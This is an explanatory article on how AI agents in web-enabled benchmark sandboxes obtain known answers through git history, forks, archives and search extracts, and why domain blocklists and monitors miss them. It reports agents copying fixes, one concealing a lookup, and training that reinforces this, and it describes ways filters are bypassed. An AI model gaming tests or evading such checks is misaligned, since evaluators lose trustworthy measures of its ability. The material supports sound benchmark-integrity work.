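# Why domain and repository blocklists fail to keep answers out of web-enabled agent sandboxes

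## What is a web-enabled sandbox, and how can an answer be inside it?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a search engine or a page reader. It issues a command, reads the output and picks the next command, sometimes for a hundred turns or more. Testers measure agents with benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for grading each result. Developers also train agents on similar tasks and call each training attempt a rollout.

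The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that the tester can discard afterwards. The sandbox is web-enabled if the agent can reach the internet while it works. The harness is the software that sets up the sandbox, runs the agent and grades the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word for both an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, and an agent harness or scaffold, which turns the bare model into an agent. Some scaffolds come with a search tool that runs outside the sandbox, so a firewall around the sandbox has no effect on it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) therefore switched these tools off separately in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of a coding benchmark.

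Each run produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Much of the evidence on how agents get their answers comes from people or other models reading these trajectories.

### A bug and a question

One task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python software, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's forms for editing linked records together went wrong when the linking field had a default value. The harness puts Django's code into a sandbox as it stood just before the developers merged their fix, and gives the agent the text of the bug report. The agent explores the code, edits some files and submits its changes. The harness then runs the tests that came with the developers' fix, which the agent has not seen, along with older tests that must keep passing. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation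 that runs benchmarks independently, SWE-bench has 2,294 such tasks from 12 projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human reviewers screened.

In a research task, the agent gets a question with one short answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, along with a search engine and a page reader. It uses these to find and submit an answer, which the grader compares with an answer key. BrowseComp is a well-known benchmark of this type, with questions that are hard to solve but answers that are easy to check.

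In both tasks, somebody had written down the answer before the agent started. The answer to the research question is in the benchmark's answer key, and benchmark makers who publish their dataset often include the key. Hacking exercises are similar. Cybench, for instance, reuses 40 challenges from past competitions in which the contestant must extract a secret string (the "flag") from a vulnerable system. Former contestants have posted walkthroughs of many of these challenges, some with the flag included.

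For the Django bug, the answer is the upstream fix, the change the project's own developers made to solve it. A benchmark's makers could keep an answer key private, but nobody can withhold the upstream fix, because it ships in later releases of Django.

### Why testers leave the network on

The easy remedy would be to unplug the sandbox, and some testers do. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation allows no network access at all.

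Others need the network for ordinary work, because agents often have to install other software that a program depends on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, ran SWE-bench Verified with the internet on so that agents could install packages with tools such as pip. CAISI later found that OpenAI's o3 had used this access to fetch newer versions of the library it was supposed to repair and read the fix there. In the training setup of *Avalon-M1* (2026) the network is off where possible, but some tasks need packages or pre-trained models from outside.

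Some tasks rely on the web. In *Arctic-SWE*, a study of training coding agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found nine SWE-bench Verified tasks whose reference tests contact live websites. Even the correct fix times out with the network off, so they dropped those tasks. Bug reports can also link to web pages and screenshots. The agents in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) had no web-fetch tool, and the researchers accepted that this would leave some bug reports incomplete.

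A benchmark like BrowseComp has to allow web access because it tests how well agents search the open web.

### What counts as contamination

CAISI calls this problem solution contamination. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, briefly defines it as a model accessing information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. CAISI's fuller definition covers information beyond what the test was meant to provide and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. For example, a programmer who meets a new bug at work cannot look up how somebody will fix it next month, so an agent that can look up the later fix during a test is in a situation the test was not meant to measure.

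This counts even if the agent breaks no rule. In CAISI's *Background* to the same study, it depends on the evaluator's intent, not on what the model understood or should have understood. The same action can therefore be fine in one test and contamination in another. For example, a research agent is doing its job when it finds a revenue figure in the company's own accounts, but finding that figure in the benchmark's answer key is contamination.

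People usually read a SWE-bench score as a forecast of how well an agent will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. If the agent copied a fix, though, its pass is evidence that it can find existing fixes. That is a useful skill, since good programmers do check whether somebody has already fixed a bug, and copying a working fix is often sensible. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the code-editor company Cursor, accepts broad access for tests meant to measure how well an agent uses everything around a codebase.

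Solution contamination is easy to confuse with training-data contamination, in which the model answers from memory because the test material was in its training data. The two need different remedies. Writing new tasks after the model's training has ended ensures that it hasn't memorized them, but CAISI points out that an agent can still look up the answers. Dan and colleagues say that their locked-down setup, which closes the network, stops retrieval during the test but does nothing about memorization.

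The finished work seldom shows whether an agent remembered the answer or looked it up. In November 2025, SWE-bench checked how often submitted patches contained the reference fix word for word, ignoring comments. The average on SWE-bench Verified was 6.7%, excluding one outlier. Such a match could come from memory or a lookup, and for a one-line bug it could simply be the obvious fix. Distinguishing memory from lookup requires reading the trajectory, where only a lookup appears as a tool call, or rerunning the same tasks with the suspected source blocked.

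### The answer in the file system

Liu and colleagues identify two ways an agent can get the fix for an already fixed bug without solving it. It can find the fix over the network or in the repository's own version history, which is available even offline.

More generally, anything left in the sandbox can reveal the answer or the fact that one exists. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution string in a configuration file included by accident. Jain describes a subtler case involving a 2019 bug in the command-line tool jq. The sandbox's copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that the bug had already been fixed, which pushed it towards looking for the fix.

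Version history is the best-documented leak of this kind. Git, the system that most software projects use to track changes, stores a project as a sequence of commits, which are saved states of the code with notes attached. For each SWE-bench task, a script built an image, the frozen file system from which the harness starts the sandbox. As Epoch AI documented, the script cloned the whole project with its full history, ran `git reset --hard` to return the files to their state before the repair, and removed the link to GitHub. The reset did not delete any commits, however. If a tag or another branch pointed to a later version, that version and everything leading up to it stayed in the hidden `.git` folder, and an agent could list those commits with `git log --all`.

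Epoch AI's engineer noticed the possibility in July 2025, while shrinking the images to save disk space, but thought it unlikely to matter for the models of the day. But in early September, Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, wrote on GitHub that the lab had found "multiple loopholes with SWE-bench Verified", according to The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025). CAISI then searched its older logs and found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had viewed commits from the future, though never the one that fixed the bug it was working on. SWE-bench's maintainers removed the future history from their images and, as Jain notes, did further cleanup in early 2026.

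The repair did not reach the images that Jain's team was using, because the team had downloaded them before the change. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 handled the Django bug from earlier. The model searched the history and found the fixing commit. It then wrote that the fix was "not yet in this codebase" and produced the identical patch, including the explanatory comments.

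It also did not cover related benchmarks. The code that built the images for SWE-bench-Multilingual, which has bugs in languages other than Python, cleaned only the Python projects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on SWE-bench-Multilingual's 300 tasks before and after a proper cleanup. None scored higher afterwards, and Opus 4.7 had the largest drop, at 8.0 percentage points.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw. This matters more now because SWE-bench Verified has little room left to separate the best models. The top score in September 2026 was 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that, on the public SWE-Bench Pro images, Opus 4.6 scored 57.45% with the future history in place and 50.58% without it. Two open-weight models gained far more from the leak, 17 and 21 points, when instructed to inspect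 the history. How much a leak inflates a score evidently depends on whether the agent looks for the leaked material. That may be why Jain, using a different harness, found a gap of less than one point for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, even after also blocking network access.

To remove the history, Liu and colleagues detach the working copy from its branch, delete every branch and tag, remove the links to other servers, erase Git's log of recent positions and have Git discard any data that is no longer referenced. Any of these steps can fail without stopping the run, so they also check the end state. This is how they found that an earlier training run had gone 240 steps without pruning.

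Removing everything after the date of a bug can still leave the answer in the repository's history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent searched the history for the original fix, found a commit with the same change and followed it almost line for line. When an old bug returns, a commit from before its return may already contain the fix. The default setup in that study therefore deletes the history and starts a new one with a single commit, as Jain's does. Epoch AI removes only what came after the bug report, so the agent has the same history a human developer would have. The single commit is safer, but it takes away a tool that developers ordinarily use.

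### Lists of places

Testers can control the history channel because they prepare the files. Nobody can remove the answers from the web, so testers who leave web access on write rules about where the agent may go. A blocklist blocks certain domains, paths or patterns and allows everything else, while an allowlist permits only the destinations on it. Dan and colleagues use an allowlist with a single entry, the model's address, whereas another team's repair of the same benchmark uses a blocklist of domains.

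A one-line allowlist is useless for an agent that has to search, so a tester might use a blocklist instead. The blocklist refuses the site that hosts the dataset, or the repository with the fix, and leaves the rest of the web open. But it blocks only the places it lists, and the same answer can be in any number of others. A fork (a copy of a repository that others can develop separately) has the fix at another address, as does a mirror (a copy that somebody keeps elsewhere). The package registry from which the agent installs its libraries may also have the fix.

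A copy affects a score only if an agent finds it, so whether this defeats blocklists in practice depends on what agents do. If agents nearly always tried the obvious address and gave up when the harness blocked it, a short blocklist would be enough.

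## How does a URL blocklist decide what to refuse?

When an agent requests a page, the filter compares the page's address with each pattern on the blocklist and refuses the request if one matches. The filter does not check the page's content, so it lets through a page containing the answers unless the tester anticipated its address.

Take an invented project called `forms`, which a developer called `acme` keeps on GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code. The fix for a bug is at `github.com/acme/forms/pull/812`. The part before the first slash is the host, which names the server, and the rest is the path, which names a page on that server. The same fix is at four other addresses:

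- `api.github.com/repos/acme/forms/pulls/812`, GitHub's version for programs
- `raw.githubusercontent.com/acme/forms/main/fields.py`, the repaired file as plain text
- `github.com/jdoe/forms/commit/3fa9c1`, in another user's fork
- `web.archive.org/web/2026/https://github.com/acme/forms/pull/812`, in a web archive

The table shows which of these addresses each kind of rule refuses, assuming that a domain rule includes subdomains and that the filter looks for regular expressions and keywords anywhere in the address. (A regular expression is a pattern with variable parts. Here `[^/]+` stands for any user name.)

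| Rule | Original page | Program version | Plain file | Fork | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain: `github.com` | refused | refused | open | refused | open |
| Subdomain: `api.github.com` | open | refused | open | open | open |
| Path prefix: `github.com/acme/forms` | refused | open | open | open | open |
| Regular expression: `github\.com/[^/]+/forms/` | refused | open | open | refused | refused |
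| Keyword: `acme/forms` | refused | refused | refused | open | refused |

No single rule stops all five. The keyword and the regular expression together would, but the regular expression also refuses every unrelated GitHub project named `forms`. Neither rule catches a fork renamed `webforms2`, or a copy of the fix pasted into a forum post whose address is a random string.

A pattern can also match too much or too little. Thunderstone's *Exclusion REX*, a manual page for a search appliance that checks regular expressions against the whole address, gives a pattern that matches the word "test" but not "retest" or "tester". Without similar limits, a rule for `acme/forms` also refuses `acme/forms-docs`, which may be documentation the agent legitimately needs. GitHub ignores capital letters in project names, so `github.com/Acme/Forms` opens the same repository but gets past a case-sensitive filter.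 GitHub also redirects a renamed project's old address to the new one, so a filter that blocks only the new address misses requests to the old one unless it checks where they redirect.

### What the search services let a tester exclude

Testers often pass a blocklist to a search service instead of writing the filter themselves, and services handle the same entry differently. Tavily, which sells web search to AI developers, applies an excluded domain to all its subdomains, but an excluded subdomain only to that exact host. Exa, a competing service, announced in *Domain Path Filter Support* (2025) that its lists accept paths and subdomain wildcards, so a tester can exclude `github.com/acme/forms` from a search and keep the rest of GitHub.

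The same entry can behave differently in two tools from one company. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the company's search tool accepts entries with a path, but its page-reading tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. A tester who copies `github.com/acme/forms` from the search tool's blocklist to the page reader's gets a rule that blocks nothing. Anthropic's tools also accept either an allowlist or a blocklist in a request, but not both, so a tester cannot allow GitHub while blocking one repository.

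The services also limit the length of the list. Linkup, another search service, accepts up to 50 excluded addresses or domains, Exa's *Search* accepts up to 1,200, and Google Cloud's *EnterpriseWebSearch* has a default limit of 2,000.

| Service | Most entries in the exclude list |
|---|---|
| Tavily, research reports | 20 |
| Linkup | 50 |
| Tavily, ordinary search | 150 |
| Exa | 1,200 |
| Google Cloud, enterprise web search | 2,000 by default |

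These limits apply to each request, so a harness can block more addresses per task if it sends a separate list for each task. Fifty entries are plenty for the known addresses of one repository, but not many if the tester wants to exclude every forum, archive and mirror that might have a copy. If the harness sends one list for a whole benchmark of 500 tasks, even 2,000 entries come to only four per task.

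Some searches do not accept a list of excluded domains. Exa, for example, returns an error if a request to its company or people search includes one. Questions about companies and people are common in research benchmarks, so the harness has to keep the agent from using these two modes or filter the results itself.

### Three places for a rule

A tester can put a rule in the search service, the page-reading tool or the sandbox's network. The rule applies only to requests that pass through that point.

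If the tester only excludes `github.com` from the search results, the agent can no longer find the repository by searching, but it may not need to. The bug report usually makes clear which project it concerns, and a model can supply the addresses of popular projects. The agent can then give the address to the page reader or run `git clone` (Git's command for copying a repository) in the shell, and the search filter doesn't check either request.

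The rule can also be in the page reader. Docker, which makes the container software that many sandboxes run on, offers a page-reading tool with a list of blocked hosts. It also offers an allowlist, and the tool rejects any address not on that list before making a network call. But these lists apply only to that tool, so they don't affect downloads that the agent starts from the shell or content that arrives with the search results.

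An agent may get the answer from search results without opening a page, and the page reader's blocklist can't prevent that. In its advanced mode, Tavily returns up to three extracts of at most 500 characters from each page, chosen for their relevance to the query, and one setting adds the text of the whole page. Exa can return full text too. Even a short extract can be enough, because the answer to a research question is often a name or a number, and many bug fixes are a few lines long.

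A rule in the sandbox's network covers shell downloads but not a search tool that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic explains that provider-side search runs on the model provider's infrastructure, and that queries and results travel over the same path as the model's own traffic. A firewall cannot block that path without cutting off the model. A connection to GitHub would not pass through the firewall anyway, because the provider's servers make it. Sometimes a search does not connect to the site at all. Tavily keeps cached copies of pages, and a developer can set it never to fetch a live version.

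Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or an earlier search result, so the model cannot make one up or supply one from memory. Anthropic introduced this restriction to stop agents from leaking private data through invented addresses, but it also makes a search filter more effective, because the tool cannot open a repository that the search never showed. The protection ends once the agent fetches a permitted page that links to the repository, since addresses on fetched pages count too. Addresses also count if they appear in the output of tools that the tester's own harness runs, which can include a shell.

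To enforce one rule everywhere, then, the tester has to write it three times, in whatever form each place accepts.

### Why the network sees the host but not the path

The rule in the network also can't check the path of most URLs, because nearly all websites now use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between the visitor and the site. When a program opens an HTTPS connection, it first sends the host name, normally in readable form, so that the server can present the right certificate. The program sends the path only after the two sides have agreed on encryption keys. A filter between them can therefore read `github.com` but not `/acme/forms/pull/812`. An ordinary proxy has the same limitation, because the program requests a connection to `github.com` and then sends the encrypted path through it.

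This filter cannot distinguish a request for the fix from a request for a harmless library that the project depends on. A tester who wants to block one repository at the network must therefore either block the whole code host, including every other project there, or decrypt the traffic. Decryption is feasible because the tester controls the sandbox and can install a certificate that makes it trust an egress proxy. The proxy answers in GitHub's place, reads the full address and, if no rule blocks that address, opens a second encrypted connection to the real site.

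Common tools have this limit. The *Network Policy* for Harbor, a framework for running agents on benchmarks, lists exact host names among the entries that a sandbox can enforce. Some of the sandbox services Harbor supports, such as Amazon's EC2, can turn the network off but cannot restrict it to a list.

Search tools and page readers receive the whole address before anything is encrypted, so they could all apply path rules. Anthropic chose to have its page reader compare only domains.

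### A blacklist for each task

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, has the best-documented per-task list. The agent has to replicate the results of one of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference, writing all the code from scratch. It may browse the internet, except for sites on that paper's blacklist, which includes the authors' own repository and any other replications online. The benchmark is meant to measure whether agents can build the experiments themselves, since other benchmarks already test how well they run existing research code.

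OpenAI enforced this blacklist only after each run and did not block the listed resources during it. The sandbox had internet access for packages and browsing. A monitor searched the log files for blacklisted terms and printed each match with a few lines of context. A person then had to review the matches, because an address can appear in search results without the agent opening it. Starace and colleagues found that agents had used blacklisted resources in 10 of 646 runs, and set the scores of those runs to zero. The UK AI Security Institute's *PaperBench Scoring Design* describes a later implementation of the benchmark that keeps the same kind of check.

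Ten of the 646 runs (1.5%) broke the rule, but the violations were very unevenly spread across models and papers. In the full results, six came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one from GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 59 completed runs, so it broke the rule in about one run in ten, while the tables show no disqualified runs for o1, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of the 20 papers account for six of the ten cases. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the rate is a poor guide to what agents do now.

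The count has a deeper problem that newer models would not fix. The monitor searches only for addresses on the blacklist, so a run passed as clean if the agent copied the authors' code from an unlisted address. A less complete list would detect fewer violations, and an empty list would detect none. The ten cases are therefore a minimum for how often agents used existing code, and they don't show how much higher the true number might be.

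To estimate what the list omits, a tester needs a method that does not rely on the list, such as reading a random sample of logs in full or comparing the submitted code with the authors' code. Keeping the logs lets the tester search them again whenever a new copy turns up, as CAISI did after the leak through version history became known.

### Blocking the repository during the run

In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) apply the block while the agent is running. Their benchmark has 500 programming tasks from 246 GitHub repositories, and many require knowledge from outside the repository, such as a migration guide or a scientific formula. To find out how much the web helps, they built SearchSWE, a coding agent with a search tool and a page reader.

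SearchSWE blocks the target repository in both search results and shell commands. Its blocklist covers the repository's addresses on GitHub and GitLab (another code host), the plain-file and program versions, direct Git operations such as cloning, and other material tied to the task that would reveal the solution. In the `forms` example, it would block the original page, the program version and the plain file, whether the agent tried to reach them through search or the shell.

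However, Chen and colleagues describe no rule for forks or package registries, and they do not count how often an agent reached a fix despite the blocklist. An agent can also get around a filter that reads only the text of shell commands by writing a script that assembles the address from pieces. The command that runs the script contains only the script's name.

With SearchSWE, seven of the eight models in the main comparison improved, mostly by two or three points. Chen and colleagues attribute such changes to external information, which they assume the blocklist limits to documentation and related projects. But a copy of the fix at an unlisted address would also raise the score. The modest gains make large-scale copying unlikely, but they can't rule out a few cases. The largest gain, from 48.48 to 56.65, came from a different setup, in which OpenAI's Codex agent got a prompt that encouraged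 searching. Chen and colleagues describe the blocklist as part of SearchSWE and do not report whether it also applied to Codex.

### How complete does a list have to be?

If *n* copies of an answer are on the web and a blocklist includes each one independently with probability *c*, it includes all of them with probability *c*ⁿ. It therefore misses at least one with probability 1 − *c*ⁿ.

If a tester lists each of 20 copies of an answer independently with probability *c* = 0.9, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. At *c* = 0.99, the chance is still 18%, so a benchmark of 500 tasks with 20 copies each would have about 91 tasks with an unblocked copy. To reduce the risk to 5% per task, *c* would have to be about 0.997.

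A blocklist doesn't catch or miss each real copy independently. One keyword rule can catch every copy with the project's name in its address, and one site missing from the list may hold several copies. This dependence makes the chance of missing at least one copy lower than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, where the list catches either all 20 copies or none, that chance at *c* = 0.9 is 10% instead of 88%. The average number of missed copies is still two, because all 20 stay open when the list fails.

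The formula also counts every copy that exists, even those an agent would never find. Let *f* be the probability that the agent finds and uses a given copy that the list misses. The chance that it uses at least one copy is then 1 − (1 − (1 − *c*)*f*)ⁿ, again assuming independence. With 20 copies, *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, this is 18%, the same as the chance that the far better list leaves a copy open. If *f* is only 0.01, it drops to 2%. Agents differ in how persistently they search, so a mediocre list can be good enough for one agent while a very good list can fail against another that searches more.

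The two probabilities are also connected. A copy the tester overlooked is probably obscure, and so harder for the agent to find. But an exclude filter can make obscure copies easier to find. Tavily returns five results by default, and once the filter has removed the well-known addresses, lower-ranked pages can take their places.

*f* has to be measured from trajectories because it can't be worked out from the list. Judging by PaperBench's logs, it seems to vary a great deal between models.

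## How often do agents take answers from the web, and does training make it worse?

In June 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding agent, published an audit of 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, where the model reasons longest before it acts. A second model read each bug report and trajectory, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known answer. Cursor reports that the agent found the merged fix or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the trajectories. It took the fix from the repository's version history in another 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

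Some of these lookups were very direct. On a task from the database Apache Druid, the agent asked GitHub which files a particular pull request (a proposed change that a project's developers review and may merge) had changed. GitHub's reply also contained the changes themselves.

Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness, which hid the version history and allowed network access only to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

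Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes, but its score fell only 14 points from 87.1% under the strict harness. It had passed about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix and 32% without one. If it could not have solved any of the retrieved tasks alone, its strict score would have been near 32%. It scored 73.0%, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks it had looked up. This estimate is rough because the strict harness also removed access to documentation and other pages that a programmer may legitimately read. Still, the share of lookups clearly overstates how much they raise a score. A tester cannot tell from a copied pass whether the agent could have solved the task without the copy.

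Cursor has a commercial interest here because it competes with other makers of coding agents, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says the company doesn't treat Composer's standard score as reliable. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model, so the 57% and 63% depend on that model's judgement. The score changes don't depend on it, because the benchmark's tests determined the scores in both harnesses.

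Jain made the same comparison on SWE-bench-Multilingual, at several effort settings. The table gives some of the results, as the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model and effort | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51 | 74.36 | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
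| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 75.30 | 74.20 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by 6.4 points in the standard harness but by only 1.6 in the strict one. Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard harness but trails it by 4.5 in the strict one. Open access can therefore change how models rank as well as how high they score.

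### Counts from other benchmarks

Dan and colleagues found the same behaviour while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. An unnamed frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and those 351 tasks make up almost half of the benchmark. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. It could therefore do about two-thirds of the copied tasks unaided, which is close to the estimate for Opus 4.8.

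Some of the 114 lost tasks may be due to bad luck, because an agent that solves a task once can fail it on the next try. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes after the leaks were blocked. Luck alone would produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, so it probably explains only a small part of the 186.

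Dan and colleagues later found a much lower count when they gave Anthropic's newer Opus 5 network access on the 642 tasks of their repaired benchmark. The agent contacted a code host in 32 runs (5%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of those.

The benchmark had changed as well as the model. In the original version, the hidden tests of 141 tasks required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never mentioned, and the repair team rewrote or discarded these tasks. An agent can hardly pass such a task by skill, but it can pass by guessing luckily or finding the original fix, so the old benchmark rewarded lookups more than the repaired one does. Opus 5 also had little need to look up answers, since it solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks with the network closed. Both explanations are plausible, but Dan and colleagues did not test either.

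Agents also look up answers to documentation tasks. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep a program's user documentation up to date. It masked each project's identity, but in a pilot with web access, agents still retrieved the pull request that the task came from, along with the developers' documentation, in 26 of 85 runs (31%). With so few runs, the true rate could be about 22% to 41%. In a further 6% of runs, the agent copied from other agents' earlier trajectories on the same host machine, which no web filter would have prevented. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that builds documentation agents.

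Two further studies ran the same tasks with the network open and closed. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used 23 tasks, most of them from public repositories, in which an agent must implement a feature in an existing video game project. Four of the five combinations of model and scaffold tested retrieved the original source code, and all four solved more tasks with the network open.

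If access made no difference, all four scores would still rise about one time in 16, so the scores alone are suggestive. Each task in the set of 23 is worth 4.3 points, and repeated runs of the same agent on the full benchmark of 72 tasks had a standard deviation of about four points. The trajectories are stronger evidence, because Che and colleagues inspected what the agents' requests had returned and found that the agents had directly reused the original code in the runs reviewed.

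*Arctic-SWE* (Liu et al.) tested an agent using the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-Bench Pro, with 60 runs in each of two settings. The agent passed 39 runs with the version history and network open and 30 with both closed. An audit found that 19 of the 39 passes had exploited a leak. The agent found the fix in the history in 17 of these and fetched source code over the network in 7, so it did both in at least five. Here too, the difference in passes was smaller than the number of leaks (nine versus 19). With 60 runs in each setting, that difference could be chance, but the trajectories record the 19 leaks.

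Opus 4.8 mostly used the web in Cursor's audit, while the Qwen agent mostly used the history. A tester who checks only one channel can therefore miss most of the copying.

The counts from 2025 are far smaller. CAISI searched logs it had collected for other purposes, using a language model to flag suspicious runs and people to check them. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt at each of 498 tasks, it confirmed two cases of code lookup for OpenAI's o3 and none for GPT-5, o4-mini, Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. On the 40 Cybench challenges, it confirmed four cases of an agent solving a challenge with a walkthrough or flag from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases. It also found that agents tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded.

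### A study that found no copying

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found no copying from the web when they tested four coding agents with web access (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, February 2026). They checked by hand whether agents had looked up the pull request behind a task. Web access made up less than 1% of all tool calls. The agents, based on Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, worked on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from lesser-known projects. The study's main question was whether AGENTS.md files, in which developers write instructions for coding agents, help the agents solve tasks.

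The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Sonnet 4.5 agent took about 54 steps per SWE-bench task, so if 1% of those steps were web requests, it would make about one request every two runs, and a single request can be enough to fetch a fix.

The manual check is better evidence, although Gloaguen and colleagues don't say how many trajectories it covered. Even a small sample would be enough to rule out a rate like the one in Cursor's audit. If 57% of runs had contained a lookup, the chance of finding none in a random sample of ten would be about 1 in 4,600. But a small sample could easily have missed lookups that occurred in only 1% or 2% of runs.

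### Why the rates differ

Differences between models account for some of this spread, from zero to 57%. Cursor's reruns used the same two harnesses throughout, and Opus 4.6's scores barely fell, while Opus 4.8's fell 9 points on one benchmark and 14 on the other. The agents in the AGENTS.md study used models older than Opus 4.6, so their clean record fits this pattern.

Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models look up fixes far more often. Ability can't be the whole explanation, because Composer 2.5 lost more points than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 under the strict harness on SWE-bench-Multilingual, even though it scored below both there. Jain also notes that the GPT models generally lost fewer points and did not show the same escalation. Differences in how companies train their models could account for this.

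The effort setting and the prompt also matter. On SWE-bench-Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 8 or 9 points at its two highest effort settings and 4 or 5 at the three lower ones. Jain found that the model tried to retrieve the fix more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. Testers who want a model's best performance may well choose these settings.

Agents also look for answers more when they are stuck. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models difficult tasks from large open-source projects in a sandbox with no network access and no later repository history. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. The same agent can therefore look for answers rarely on an easy benchmark and often on a hard one.

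Older tasks usually have more copies of their answers online, because a fix from 2019, for example, has had years to spread into releases, forks and articles. If nobody has fixed the bug yet, there is no fix to copy. But a model is also more likely to remember an old fix, so it may not need to search. None of these studies breaks down lookups by task age, so it's unclear which effect is larger.

Finally, the studies count different things, so the 57% and the 5% are not estimates of the same quantity. Cursor's auditor counted retrieved answers whether or not the run passed, while CAISI reported only lookups that led to a successful solution. Dan and colleagues counted word-for-word copies in one case and any contact with a code host in the other. Liu and colleagues count any Git command that reaches past the buggy version, but Gui treats listing the full history as legitimate because programmers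 do it all the time.

### How training reinforces a leak

Developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, the harness scores each attempt, or rollout, and an algorithm adjusts the model to repeat what led to high scores. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues reported training a nine-billion-parameter model this way on repositories with a leak: they still contained commits made after the buggy version. The share of rollouts that used a Git command to reach those later commits rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

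Rollouts in which the agent took answers from the web earned 0.30 more reward on average than those in which it didn't. A pass earns 1 and an ordinary failure 0, so this corresponds to about 30 extra passes per 100 rollouts. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they compared rollouts from the same stage of training. If they didn't, part of the difference may come from the model getting better at fixing bugs as training went on.

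In the 60-run test, a model of this size had been much less likely to exploit leaks than the 27-billion-parameter model. So a small model may rarely exploit leaks at first and still learn to do so in training.

This happens because of how the algorithm assigns credit. In group-relative methods, which Liu and colleagues use, the model attempts the same task several times. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The algorithm makes the choices in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The reward depends on the tests, and a copied fix passes them just as an original one does.

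The table shows three invented groups of eight rollouts.

| Task | What the rollouts do | Average reward | Advantage of a lookup | Advantage of an honest pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 look up the fix and pass, 6 pass honestly | 1 | 0 | 0 | no failures |
| Medium | 2 look up the fix and pass, 2 pass honestly, 4 fail | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hard | 1 looks up the fix and passes, 7 fail | 0.125 | +0.875 | no honest passes | −0.125 |

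On the easy task every rollout passes, so the model learns nothing from the group. On the medium task an honest pass gets the same credit as a lookup, but four of the six honest attempts fail. The advantages add up to −1 for the honest attempts and +1 for the lookups, so the algorithm pushes the model towards looking up the fix.

The effect is strongest on the hard task. All eight rollouts would fail without the lookup, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The lookup makes copying the only successful behaviour in the group.

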